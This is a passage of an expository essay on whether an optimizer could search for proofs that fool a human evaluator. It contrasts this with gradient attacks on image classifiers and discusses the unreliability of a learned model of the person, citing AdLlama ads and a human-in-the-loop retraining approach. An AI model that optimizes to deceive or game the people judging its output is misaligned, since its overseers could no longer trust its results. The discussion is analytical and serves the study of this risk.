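Even if such proofs exist, an optimizer might not be able to find them. If one proof in a billion would fool the mathematician, a random search through a million proofs would have about a one in a thousand chance of including one. A guided search could do better, but only if small changes to ordinary proofs made them slightly more convincing, which would give the search a direction to follow. An attacker with access to an image classifier can calculate that direction from the network. Nobody can do this for a human mind, so the optimizer has to use a model of the person.

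That model is least reliable in the tail, where a high score may be a mistake, as with the strangest ads AdLlama could write. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest testing the result on people, retraining the model on their responses and repeating, and they expect this will often work. With a careful evaluator, though, each repetition requires more verdicts, which are slow and expensive to get.
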